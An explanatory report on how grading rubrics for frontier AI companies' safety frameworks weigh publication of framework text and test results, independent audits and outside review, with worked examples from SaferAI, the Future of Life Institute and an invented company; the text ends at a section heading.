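# Disclosure and outside review in rubrics for grading AI safety frameworks

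## Safety frameworks and why graders ask about disclosure and outside review

An AI safety framework is a company's published policy for keeping catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models at an acceptable level. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The risks include help with building biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. Outside bodies grade the frameworks with rubrics, which are fixed sets of criteria with a scale and sometimes weights. Some criteria cover the safety measures themselves, while others cover how much the company tells outsiders and who outside the company checks its work.

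The threshold for catastrophe is not settled. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set it at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, and acknowledged that the figures were somewhat arbitrary. There is also no universal standard for how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, so each company decides for itself.

### What a framework contains

Frameworks typically have four parts, which Alaga and colleagues label risk identification, risk assessment, risk mitigation and risk governance. Under identification, the company works out how its models could lead to a catastrophe and which abilities would make that possible. Assessment covers the tests for those abilities and how the company will interpret the results. Under mitigation, the company lists the safeguards required for each level of ability and the point at which it would stop developing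 or releasing a model. Governance covers who makes these decisions, who oversees them, and what the company tells outsiders about them.

An if-then rule links assessment to mitigation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a requirement that, if a measure of danger reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a set level too.

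An invented company, Larch, has this rule in its framework: if a model working alone breaks into at least 5 of 20 practice computer networks, Larch will not give customers access to it until the company's filters stop at least 95 of 100 attack requests that its testers write. Five break-ins is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Ninety-five blocked requests is the pass mark for the safeguard. Larch tests its new model, which breaks into 4 networks, and concludes that the model is below the threshold. This conclusion is called a threshold determination, and so is a finding that safeguards are sufficient. Larch then puts the model on sale without the filters.

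### What outsiders cannot see

Larch wrote the rule, built the practice networks, ran the test, interpreted the result and made the decision, and it also collects the revenue. A customer or a legislator sees only what Larch chooses to publish, which could be one sentence reporting that the model did not reach the cyber threshold. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to company safety practices, describes a "large information asymmetry" between AI developers and the people who oversee or use their systems.

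Alaga and colleagues mention the worry that a company may engage in "safety washing", making its framework out to be better than it is. They also point out that even a company acting in good faith can have serious blind spots, and that outsiders still need some reason to trust its efforts.

There is a reasonable case for giving companies discretion, because tests for dangerous abilities are immature, someone has to exercise judgment, and the developer usually knows the model best. The UK government thought it unlikely that anyone could define a set of observations that would reliably catch every known risk, and suggested that companies also weigh expert forecasts and surprising results from exploratory testing. Stelling and colleagues grant that discretion may be pragmatic, but they found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development.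 They object that such wording leaves outsiders unable to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. They thought the 12 frameworks they read were better suited to internal use than to holding a company to account.

The argument for discretion also strengthens the argument for outside review. When a decision rests on judgment, a reviewer has to see how the company reached it, because they can't check it by comparing a number with a rule.

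### Four questions and a separate channel

Someone outside Larch may want to know what the company promised, what it found, whether the finding is right, and whether the company kept its promise. Each question needs different evidence and has its own criterion.

Larch's promise is in the text of its framework, so the matching criterion is publication of that text. The wording matters as much as publication, because an outsider can check "at least 5 of 20 networks" against events but can hardly check "we will consider further safeguards as appropriate." Even Larch's rule is incomplete, since the company never specified how many attempts the model gets at each network.

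Larch's findings belong in a separate document, often a report released alongside the model. The relevant criterion is publication of assessment results. A company can publish an admirable framework and then release a model, saying only that it "passed". If Larch gives the full figure, readers learn that the model scored 4 of 20, one network short of the threshold, and that the testers gave it only one try at each network.

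It is harder to tell whether the finding is right, and publication may not settle it. Suppose the model has a one-in-five chance of breaking into any given network on each try. With one try at each of the 20 networks, it would get into 4 on average, but by chance it would reach the threshold of 5 in about 37% of runs. Larch could therefore easily have reached the opposite conclusion if it had run the test again. With three independent tries per network, the same model's chance of getting into each one would rise to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. It would then get into almost 10 networks on average, twice the threshold under the same rule.

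The UK government advised companies to tie thresholds to observations specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached a threshold. Larch's rule fails that test. To notice this, someone independent has to examine how Larch ran its trial or repeat it. Graders look for such a check when they assess outside review of threshold determinations.

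The remaining question is whether the company follows its own framework. Suppose Larch's next model gets into 9 networks, and the company announces that it will hold the model back until the filters pass. It may do so, but the sales team may already have given three large customers access, or a manager may have signed off even though the filters stopped only 91 requests. Access logs and test records would show what happened, but outsiders don't have them. The criterion is therefore an independent audit of adherence, also called a compliance review, which checks whether a company does what its framework says.

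A company can pass an audit and still have a bad framework. If 5 of 20 was a reckless threshold, Larch could keep every promise and still sell something dangerous. Detecting this requires an adequacy review, in which outsiders check whether the framework, as carried out, is good enough for the risk.

Transparency is how far outsiders can learn what a company has committed to, why, and what its assessments found. It includes publishing the text of the framework and the results. External scrutiny is the examination of the framework, the assessments or the company's conduct by people outside the company, and it includes reviews and audits. A company can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it might publish every test result but allow no outside review, or open its records to an auditor whose report is never published.

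Companies can also notify governments separately and give them fuller answers than they give the public. The UK government explained that this might be useful because a summary of test results may be fit to publish when the detailed techniques for drawing out a dangerous ability are not. It suggested that companies tell the relevant authorities when a model meets a risk threshold and what safeguards they propose, then notify them again before deployment, once they have put the safeguards in place and assessed the remaining risk. Under this suggestion, Larch would send its first notice when its second model reached 9 networks, while officials still had time to object. The public would learn nothing directly from that notice, so a grader should not count a private letter to a ministry as publication.

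### Where the criteria came from

In September 2023 the British Technology Secretary asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. They did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a few days before an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The same day, the government published *Emerging processes*, which set out nine groups of practices, ranging from capability thresholds to labels for AI-generated material. The practices included testing by independent evaluators before release, reports to governments, and some means for outsiders to verify that companies carried out their policies as intended. The government mandated none of these practices. It called the document a potential menu and thought companies were best placed to judge what applied to them.

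Before the summit opened, 15 researchers scored six companies on 42 practices from the UK Government's list. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, was published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. A company got 2 points for meeting a practice, 1 for perhaps meeting it and 0 for failing to, with a maximum of 84. Anthropic came first with 82%, or about 69 points. Google DeepMind and Microsoft had 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. None did particularly well on sharing information with governments, and none met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine the data that goes into a model. Amazon lost points partly because it made no commitment to third-party auditing.

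These percentages are less precise than they look. The reviewers gave every practice equal weight and treated the government's list of options as a list of best practices. They also graded documents, as outside graders generally must, so misreading a question could lower a company's score as much as a real gap in practice. Anthropic lost points mainly on data controls and audits, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought the company had taken a question about training data in general to be about user data.

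The next step came from the companies. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 organizations agreed to a set of voluntary promises, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai. The archive copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has three outcomes:

1. Organizations effectively identify, assess and manage risks when developing and deploying their frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones.
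2. They are accountable for developing and deploying those models safely.
3. Their approaches to safety are appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments.

The signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France. Under the third outcome, they promised to be public about how they carry out the other commitments, with an exception for sensitive information. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. Because of the words "if at all", a company that involved no outsiders could meet this commitment by saying so. But the commitment lists risks and adherence separately, so a grader could now ask each company about outside review of both.

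That September, Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published the first academic rubric for safety frameworks, when only four companies had published a framework. The rubric has three categories that correspond roughly to the Seoul outcomes. The last category, assurance, covers transparency and external scrutiny. They hoped grades would expose weaknesses, inform the public and start a race to the top among companies that want to look responsible. They also thought regulators might one day have to judge these documents, and they wanted people to start practicing because the skill would take time to build.

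### Whom the new laws cover

Regulators now have that job in several places. In the European Union, the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is for the small number of providers whose models fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and a provider may show by other means that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, with xAI signed up to the safety and security chapter alone. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, they became enforceable for new models in August 2026 and will become enforceable for existing ones in August 2027. Three American states use the same two thresholds, according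 to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer, which has heavier duties, also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, including its affiliates' revenue. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models developed, deployed or operating in the state. Illinois's SB 315 covers companies that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in Illinois. Its disclosure statement is due from 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit requirements apply from 1 January 2028.

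## How existing rubrics define and weight these criteria

Graders can start from three published designs. The first gives disclosure and outside review their own category, the second spreads them through a long list, and the third has a panel of experts decide how much they count.

### A category of its own

Alaga and colleagues put transparency and external scrutiny in a separate category, assurance, which covers whether third parties can vouch that the framework would keep risks acceptable and that the company will follow it. The other categories are effectiveness, with the criteria credibility and robustness, and adherence, with feasibility, compliance and empowerment. Each of the seven criteria has indicators, which are questions that make it concrete. Assurance has five of the 21 indicators.

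Three of these indicators belong to transparency. Clarity requires wording that is understandable, precise, concise and consistent. Comprehensiveness requires the company to include key elements, such as the pass mark for a test, in enough detail that an outsider could carry out the framework from the description alone. Ideally, the company also publishes the results of any audits or expert reviews. For rationales, it should explain its main choices, such as why it thinks certain safeguards are enough for a given level of ability. Larch's rule about breaking into 5 of 20 networks would do well on clarity, badly on comprehensiveness because it omits the number of tries, and worse on rationales because Larch gives no reason for choosing 5 instead of 3.

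External scrutiny has two indicators, expert review and implementation audits. Expert review assesses whether the framework is adequate, and should take place while the company is drafting it and at every update. An implementation audit checks whether the company is complying with the framework, and should happen regularly, perhaps once a year.

None of the five indicators directly covers publishing a particular model's test results, having outsiders check a particular threshold determination, or notifying a government, so a grader who cares about these has to add them. Other categories also include some outside involvement. Under credibility, graders ask whether relevant experts agree that the framework would work. Under robustness, they ask whether the company stress tests the framework, possibly with help from outsiders who try to find its weaknesses.

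Graders give each criterion a letter from A to F, including E. The letter combines three judgments: how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort matches the stakes. For an A, any further improvement would be marginal. At C, the framework satisfies the core of the criterion but has notable gaps, and the effort falls just short of what the stakes require. At F, almost every part needs work. The three judgments can conflict. For example, a company may work very hard on a framework that outsiders still can't follow. The definitions include no rule for that case. Alaga and colleagues warn that graders may struggle to tell the middle tiers apart.

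"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests three ways of collecting grades. In a survey, independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade each criterion, and the organizers report the averages. In a Delphi study, the experts also see anonymized summaries of each other's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may then change their grades. In an audit, the graders get confidential documents and can interview staff. The choice matters for assurance because a survey respondent can judge how clear a text is, but will have trouble judging whether last year's implementation audit was thorough.

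The rubric has no weights. Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade because the criteria probably don't matter equally, and they give the example of a framework with an F on credibility and robustness and an A on everything else. If an A is worth 5 points and an F is worth 0, that framework averages 25/7, or about 3.6, which is between a B and a C, even though nobody has reason to think the policy would work. They also expect readers to average the grades anyway, with equal weights. If so, the rubric is equally weighted in practice without saying so. Assurance's share of the average would then depend on the level at which a reader averages, since it makes up one of three categories (33%), two of seven criteria (29%) and five of 21 indicators (24%).

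In a footnote they sketch a formula for graders who do want a total:

(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

Multiplying the category scores penalizes frameworks with uneven scores. Suppose one framework scores 5, 5 and 1 out of 5, with assurance last, and another scores 3 in all three categories. The first has the higher sum, 11 against 9, but the lower product, 25 against 27. The weights in this formula don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every framework's score by the same constant. Doubling the weight on assurance, for example, turns 25 and 27 into 50 and 54. To make assurance count for more in a product, a grader has to raise its score to a power, such as by squaring it, which gives 25 and 81.

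### Fifteen criteria among 65

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, spread the criteria for disclosure and outside review across their rubric. The rubric has four dimensions, each worth 25% of the total: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Together they contain 65 criteria, each with a checklist and a weight based on the researchers' own view of its importance.

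The graders scored only the text of the framework, so research papers and reports on particular models earned no credit. They reasoned that a framework is a standing commitment, while a model report may describe something the company did only once. They also wanted to avoid favoring large companies that publish a lot.

The possible marks are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers think distinguishing no mention from a bare mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling entries. A mark of 25% means partial coverage with sparse detail, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% means substantial detail with minor gaps. Wording such as "we may" earns a lower mark than "we will". One researcher gave the initial marks in three dimensions and another in governance, then two more checked all the marks for consistency.

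The marks measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good that commitment is. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well on external audit and then pick auditors with too little expertise or independence, which the score would not reflect. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that got the highest mark for external auditors. The full quotations and reasoning behind each mark are public, so readers who suspect bias can check them.

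Fifteen of the 65 criteria concern disclosure or third parties. Each criterion's share of the total score is its own weight multiplied by the weights of the categories above it. For example, governance is 25% of the total, audit is 20% of governance, and external auditors are half of audit, so external auditors count for 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 2.5%, of the total. In the table, a risk model is a step-by-step account of how a danger could lead to harm.

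| Criterion | What the company must commit to or provide for full marks | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party search for unknown risks | Outsiders look for new risks before deployment. The framework gives their time, resources, access and expertise, and explains why these are adequate. | 1.5% |
| Published risk models | A published risk model for every type of risk, minus dangerous details, including models the company did not prioritize. The company also publishes its method, the experts involved and the scenarios, and justifies that its search was thorough. | 4% |
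| Third-party validation of risk models | Independent experts review the final risk models and are accountable for their opinions. A company without such a review explains why. | 2% |
| Third-party verification of security measures | A structured outside process, such as a security audit, shows that the measures suffice before a model reaches the capability threshold. The company explains how it chooses experts and guarantees their independence. | Only if higher |
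| Third-party verification of safeguards against misuse | A structured outside process, such as attacks by outside testers, shows that the safeguards suffice. The company explains its choice of experts and makes their reports available, minus sensitive details. | Only if higher |
| Vetting of capability tests | Independent third parties review the test methods. The company explains how it chooses them and guarantees their independence. | 0.75% |
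| Replication of capability tests | Outsiders repeat the company's tests or run them in its place. | 0.75% |
| Vetting of safeguard tests | Independent third parties review how the company tests its safeguards. | 1.5% |
| Replication of safeguard tests | Outsiders repeat the tests or run them in the company's place. The company explains how it chooses them and guarantees their independence. | 1.5% |
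| Sharing of evaluation results | The company promptly notifies the authorities when a model reaches a threshold, and publishes all its assessments of dangers and safeguards under criteria it has set in advance. | 1.06% |
| Non-interference | Outside evaluators write their reports independently. | 0.19% |
| External auditors | Outside experts or an audit firm review risks, controls and adherence to the framework, ideally with full independence and enough access. | 2.5% |
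| Reporting on risks | The company tells outsiders which risks its models pose, and specifies what information it will give. | 0.42% |
| Reporting on governance | The company describes its governance bodies and how they interact. | 0.42% |
| Sharing with peers and governments | The company specifies what it will share and with whom. | 0.42% |

On a strict count, disclosure and outside review carry 13% of the weight. External auditors account for 2.5%, the three governance criteria on reporting and sharing for a combined 1.25%, the two criteria on evaluation results for another 1.25%, and the four on vetting and replication for 4.5%. The third-party search for unknown risks and the third-party validation of risk models together add 3.5%. Counting the criterion on published risk models, worth 4%, would raise the total to 17%, but that criterion requires a company to have risk models as well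 as publish them.

One might also count a criterion, worth 0.9%, on consulting the public or regulators about how much risk is acceptable, though these outsiders only advise the company before it sets its limit and don't check anything.

A company that ignored all fifteen criteria but met every other one perfectly would score 83%. For comparison, Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best mark any company achieved on each criterion would score 54%.

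Some of the differences within the 17% look accidental. Outside checks of safeguard tests count twice as much as outside checks of capability tests (3% against 1.5%), although the groups they belong to have equal weight. This seems to be because the capability group has four criteria and the safeguard group has only two. The low weight on non-interference is even odder, because much of the value of outside testing depends on a company's promise to let evaluators write freely. None of the 12 companies made that promise, which would have gained each of them less than a fifth of a point.

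### Outside verification that counts only if it is higher

Two of the fifteen criteria have no fixed weight. They cover third-party verification of security measures and of safeguards against misuse, and the same rule applies to both. The grader first works out a mark for the company's own account, with 60% of the weight on how precisely it defines its measures and 40% on its evidence that they are sufficient. The grader then compares this with the mark for third-party verification and keeps whichever is higher:

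mark = max(0.6 × definition + 0.4 × evidence, third-party verification)

Suppose Larch scores 50% for defining its safeguards and 25% for evidence, which together give its own account a score of 40%. If it scores 25% for third-party verification, its mark stays at 40%, the same as with no outside verification. If it scores 75%, its mark becomes 75% and its own account no longer counts.

Stelling and colleagues justify such rules by saying that companies can reach the same goal in different ways. An auditor who checks what a company actually does can hold it to account even when its public commitments are loose, and the rules are meant to reward that.

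In practice, the rule raised no company's score, and every total would have been the same if Stelling and colleagues had deleted both third-party verification criteria. Third-party verification never scored higher than the company's own account in the 24 comparisons, which covered two sets of measures at each of 12 companies. The two tied twice, at zero, for the security measures of xAI and of the South Korean company Naver. The closest result above zero was for G42's safeguards against misuse, where third-party verification earned 25% and the company's own account 30%.

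Each of the two groups is worth 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.35, or about 4.4% of the total, so the rule could have changed scores. If G42 had earned 50% for third-party verification of its safeguards, its mark for that group would have risen from 30% to 50% and its total by about 0.9 points. A company with no account of its own could gain 8.75 points from perfect outside verification in both groups. The fifteen criteria together are therefore worth 17 points to a company with full marks on everything else and 25.75 points to one with no marks on anything else.

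Outside verification usually works together with a company's own account, but the rule treats it as a substitute. A reviewer can hardly confirm that safeguards meet a standard if the company never defined the safeguards or the standard, and a company's own evidence is more believable once an outsider has examined it. The rule also gives the best-documented companies the least reason to seek outside review. Amazon's own account of its security measures earned 74%, so an outside process scoring 75% would have added one point to that group and 0.04 points to the total.

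A grader could instead give third-party verification a fixed share of the score, such as 20%, and leave 80% for the company's own account. Larch would then get 32% without any outside verification, 37% if its verification scored 25%, and 47% if it scored 75%, so every improvement would raise its total. A grader could also cap the score at 50% for any company that offers only its own evidence. That would lower Amazon's score from 74% to 50%, which may be harsh on a company that details its security over nearly three pages, but it would reflect how little an outsider can confirm from those pages.

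### A panel that sets its own weights

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade for each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The letters convert to American grade points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. A company's domain score is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

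The evidence covers what companies do as well as what they promise. Reviewers saw model reports, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and in the risk assessment domain they were to judge assessments that companies had carried out, not ones they had only promised. The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey that asked, among other things, about each company's financial, governance and commercial ties to its outside evaluators, which companies' frameworks are unlikely to include. Five of the nine companies replied. Taking part in the survey is itself an indicator under information sharing, so a company that ignores it loses credit there as well as the chance to supply evidence.

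Disclosure and outside review appear in several domains:

- Risk assessment has indicators for independent review of the company's safety evaluations, for testing by unaffiliated experts before release, and for rewards to outsiders who report safety problems. Another covers how openly the company describes its methods for drawing out dangerous abilities.
- Information sharing includes reports of serious incidents and notices to governments, along with publication of the instructions that steer a deployed model. It also includes matters further from the subject, such as a company's position on AI legislation.
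- Safety frameworks has an indicator for risk governance, which covers independent oversight and public disclosure of how the company manages risk.

The Future of Life Institute's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions. The institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on the evidence SaferAI had gathered, but its own panel did all the scoring. The panel also had newer documents. For Anthropic, it read version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate compliance framework, whereas Stelling and colleagues had graded version 2.2. The two sets of grades are still not fully independent. If SaferAI's list omits something important, both groups of graders are likely to miss it, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it would be if each had built its own rubric.

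Each domain counts for one sixth of the overall score, and reviewers weigh the indicators within a domain as they see fit. If they weighed them equally, each indicator would count for 1/36 of the total (2.8%) in risk assessment, 1/24 (4.2%) in safety frameworks and 1/60 (1.7%) in information sharing. Independent review and testing before release would together count for 5.6%. But reviewers could ignore both or base the whole risk assessment grade on them, so their actual share could be anywhere from 0 to 16.7%. Outsiders can't work it out because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

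Independent audits of adherence fall within the risk governance indicator, alongside risk ownership, internal oversight and safety culture. If the panel followed SaferAI's weights within that indicator, external auditors would count for a tenth of its 4.2%, or about 0.4% of the overall score.

### Where to put the criteria, and how much they should count

A separate category makes the grades for disclosure and outside review hard to miss. In a sample table of invented grades, Alaga and colleagues include a framework with an A for transparency and a B for external scrutiny, but a D for credibility and an E for feasibility. A reader sees at once that the company is open about a poor policy. In a rubric that scatters these criteria, the same company would get a middling total, and the reader would have to search dozens of marks to find out why.

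Scattering these criteria across a rubric keeps each check next to the thing checked, which is useful to a company that wants to improve. A grade like "External scrutiny: D" gives it little to work on. SaferAI's list would show that outsiders audit its security but nobody repeats its tests for dangerous abilities, and problems in these two areas need different remedies. The drawback is that the overall weight of outside review becomes a by-product of many small decisions. Stelling and colleagues publish a score for each dimension but none for disclosure or outside review as a whole, so readers have to add up the pieces to get the 17%.

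A grader can avoid most of this by leaving the criteria where they are, labeling each one that concerns disclosure or outside review, and deliberately choosing the combined weight of the labeled criteria.

Equal weights are the obvious default for that combined figure, and they spare the grader from having to defend the weights to companies that scored badly. But a topic's share of the total then depends on how finely its criteria are divided. Fifteen criteria out of 65 would carry 23% of the weight, and splitting the criterion for external auditors into separate ones for compliance and adequacy would raise that to 24%, even if the grader's priorities stayed the same. Unequal weights at least force the grader to state a view on how much each criterion matters. A panel's discretionary weights are the most flexible, since an expert can respond to something that isn't on the checklist, but they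 are also the hardest to compare over time. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 of its indicators from the previous edition and changed little about the panel, but a company's grade could still change because a reviewer's priorities had changed. The institute acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistency.

A fair argument for giving transparency a small explicit weight is that it already has a large indirect effect on scores, because graders who work from published text can't credit what a company keeps to itself. In SaferAI's scheme, a company with superb security that wrote nothing about it would lose up to 4.4 points for security measures, more than three times the combined weight of the three reporting and sharing criteria in governance. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

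That argument doesn't apply to outside review. An audit adds little to a company's marks on other criteria, but it greatly affects how much anyone should trust those marks. Stelling and colleagues say that without independent auditing, outsiders can't distinguish a company that breaks good promises from one that keeps them. Suppose a grader thinks companies keep 70% of their promises when nobody checks and 90% when an auditor does. A framework whose promises are worth 50 points would then deliver 35 points of safety without an audit and 45 with one. These numbers are invented, though not unreasonable, and they make the audit worth 10 points, four times the maximum SaferAI's weights allow. The gain also grows with the quality of the framework, which a fixed weight can't represent. If the promises were worth 20 points, the same audit would add only 4.

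## Grading the published framework text and its revisions

After setting the weights, a grader looks first at the framework itself, because people can't hold a company to commitments they can't read. Alaga and colleagues propose three transparency indicators (clarity, comprehensiveness and rationales) that cover the current text. Their rubric also has an indicator for revisions, but it falls under robustness and covers whether the company keeps its framework up to date. A grader has to add a criterion to assess whether outsiders can follow the changes.

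### Clarity, comprehensiveness and rationales

When a framework's text is unclear, two people can read it and come away with different ideas of what the company has promised. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, set the threshold for automated AI research at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in April that this could mean either doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, which it had intended, or doubling the productivity of researchers.

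The two readings imply very different amounts of progress. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic supposes that in a normal year companies use 3 times as much computing power and make their methods 3 times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years' gains into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less, since twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. In the same version, from July, Anthropic also clarified that a model doesn't cross the threshold if overall progress is steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

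A low-effort way to grade clarity is to pick the most important commitments and ask two graders to write down independently what would violate each one. If they agree on three out of five, the framework scores 60%, and the company gets a list of two passages to rewrite.

Alaga and colleagues judge comprehensiveness by asking whether third parties could carry out the framework from the text alone, as scientists should be able to repeat an experiment from its published description. This test is very good at finding gaps. To apply Larch's rule, for example, someone would need to know not only the missing number of tries, but also how sophisticated the 100 attack requests should be and whether a network counts if the model gets only partway in.

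The test is too demanding as a standard for full marks, though. Anthropic's first policy contained details of this kind, such as the share of computing power to use for drawing out a model's abilities (1%) and a sixfold buffer in scale between current models and a capability threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced both with more general requirements. It explained that specific methods go out of date, and that the science of testing was too immature to say how large the buffer should be. A third party would also need skill, which a document can't supply, and some details that a company may have good reason to withhold. The test also conflicts with clarity, since Alaga and colleagues want the text to be as short as possible.

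A fairer test is whether an outsider with access to the company's records could use the text to decide whether the company had followed it. Under this test, Larch would have to state the number of tries but wouldn't have to publish its 20 practice networks. It could put longer procedures in a linked annex. Stelling and colleagues would give no credit for an annex, but a reasonable compromise is to count it if the framework commits the company to keeping it current and archiving old versions.

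Rationales need separate treatment because a weak reason can still be useful to outsiders. Cohere, a company that builds AI models for businesses, leaves nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating models out of its framework because it considers research on their likelihood immature. Stelling and colleagues gave it no more than 10% for justifying what it excludes. That score may be fair as a judgment of risk management, but it seems harsh as a judgment of transparency, since critics know exactly which claim to dispute. OpenAI and Meta give critics less to dispute, because they list the conditions a risk must meet to be included, such as being severe and measurable, but don't explain why the risks they left out fail to meet them.

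### "May", "will" and honest uncertainty

SaferAI gives lower marks when a framework says a company "may" do something than when it says the company "will", and this can change a ranking. It gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, partly because Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts safety research and other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

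A commitment needs more than a firm verb. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic says that if it is well ahead of its competitors it "will delay" development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". That condition depends on what Anthropic believes, which an outsider can't check. A grader should therefore look for an observable trigger, a definite action and a named decision-maker, and give little credit for a "will" that lacks them.

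Firm wording makes missed commitments easier to identify. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. Nobody could have identified this lapse if the policy had only promised to test "regularly". But Anthropic also found that the deadline encouraged rushed work, and it extended the interval to six months.

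Companies can reply that flexible wording is sometimes the honest choice. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. A company in this position would overstate what it knows if it promised a precise response to a precise score.

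Penalizing flexibility could also reward companies for setting themselves easy requirements. Anthropic had left the safeguards for its higher risk levels largely undefined. It wrote that it could have defined them in ways that made compliance easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. A company that did this could keep every "will" in its text and score well with a grader who counted binding verbs.

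These are good arguments for flexibility about methods, but much weaker ones for flexibility about whether to act at all. Larch could admit that it doesn't know which filter will work and still promise to withhold the model until some filter stops 95 of 100 attacks. A grader can give that promise full marks while marking down "we may delay release as appropriate", which doesn't commit Larch to anything.

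A company can also say when it will resolve an uncertainty. Alaga and colleagues suggest that a framework state the conditions under which it remains valid and the points at which the company must update it before going further. If Larch writes, "We will define the next threshold before we train a model with ten times the computing power," it is being honest about what it doesn't know, and outsiders can check whether it did what it said.

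A grade on transparency concerns what outsiders can check. Discretion may suit a framework meant mainly to help the company learn, but it leaves outsiders knowing less about what the company will do.

### Two revisions that left outsiders with less

Two companies changed their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them, so the researchers could compare the versions. The table leaves out changes that affected only how much risk a company would accept.

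| Company | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Commits to having outside testers attack its safeguards | "May" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | Commits to notifying law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Names four sources of evidence for monitoring after release, including misuse incidents and continued testing | Refers only to "post-market monitoring" |
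| Google DeepMind | "Will" update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, through attack testing and revised threat models | "May" update it if monitoring makes this necessary |
| Google DeepMind | Sets an AI research threshold with an example figure, twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress | Refers to substantial acceleration over "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Names three councils that oversee the framework | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

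xAI also removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, a model xAI had released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. A reader of the August text alone would have no way of knowing that. xAI could object that a draft isn't a promise, but removing a threshold just after a model has exceeded it calls for an explanation.

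Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that either company may have learned that its earlier commitments were badly designed, or improved its internal practice while simplifying the public document. But they object that neither company clearly justified its revision, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had learned from experience or retreated from its commitments.

Such changes barely affect the total score in an ordinary rubric, which is a good reason to grade revisions separately. When xAI dropped its promise of outside testing, it lost marks on external auditors (2.5% of SaferAI's total), replication of safeguard tests (1.5%), and third-party verification of safeguards, which counts only when it scores higher than the company's own account. If the first two marks had each fallen from 50% to 10%, the total would have dropped by 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1.5, or 1.6 points out of 100.

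### When a company explains what it gave up

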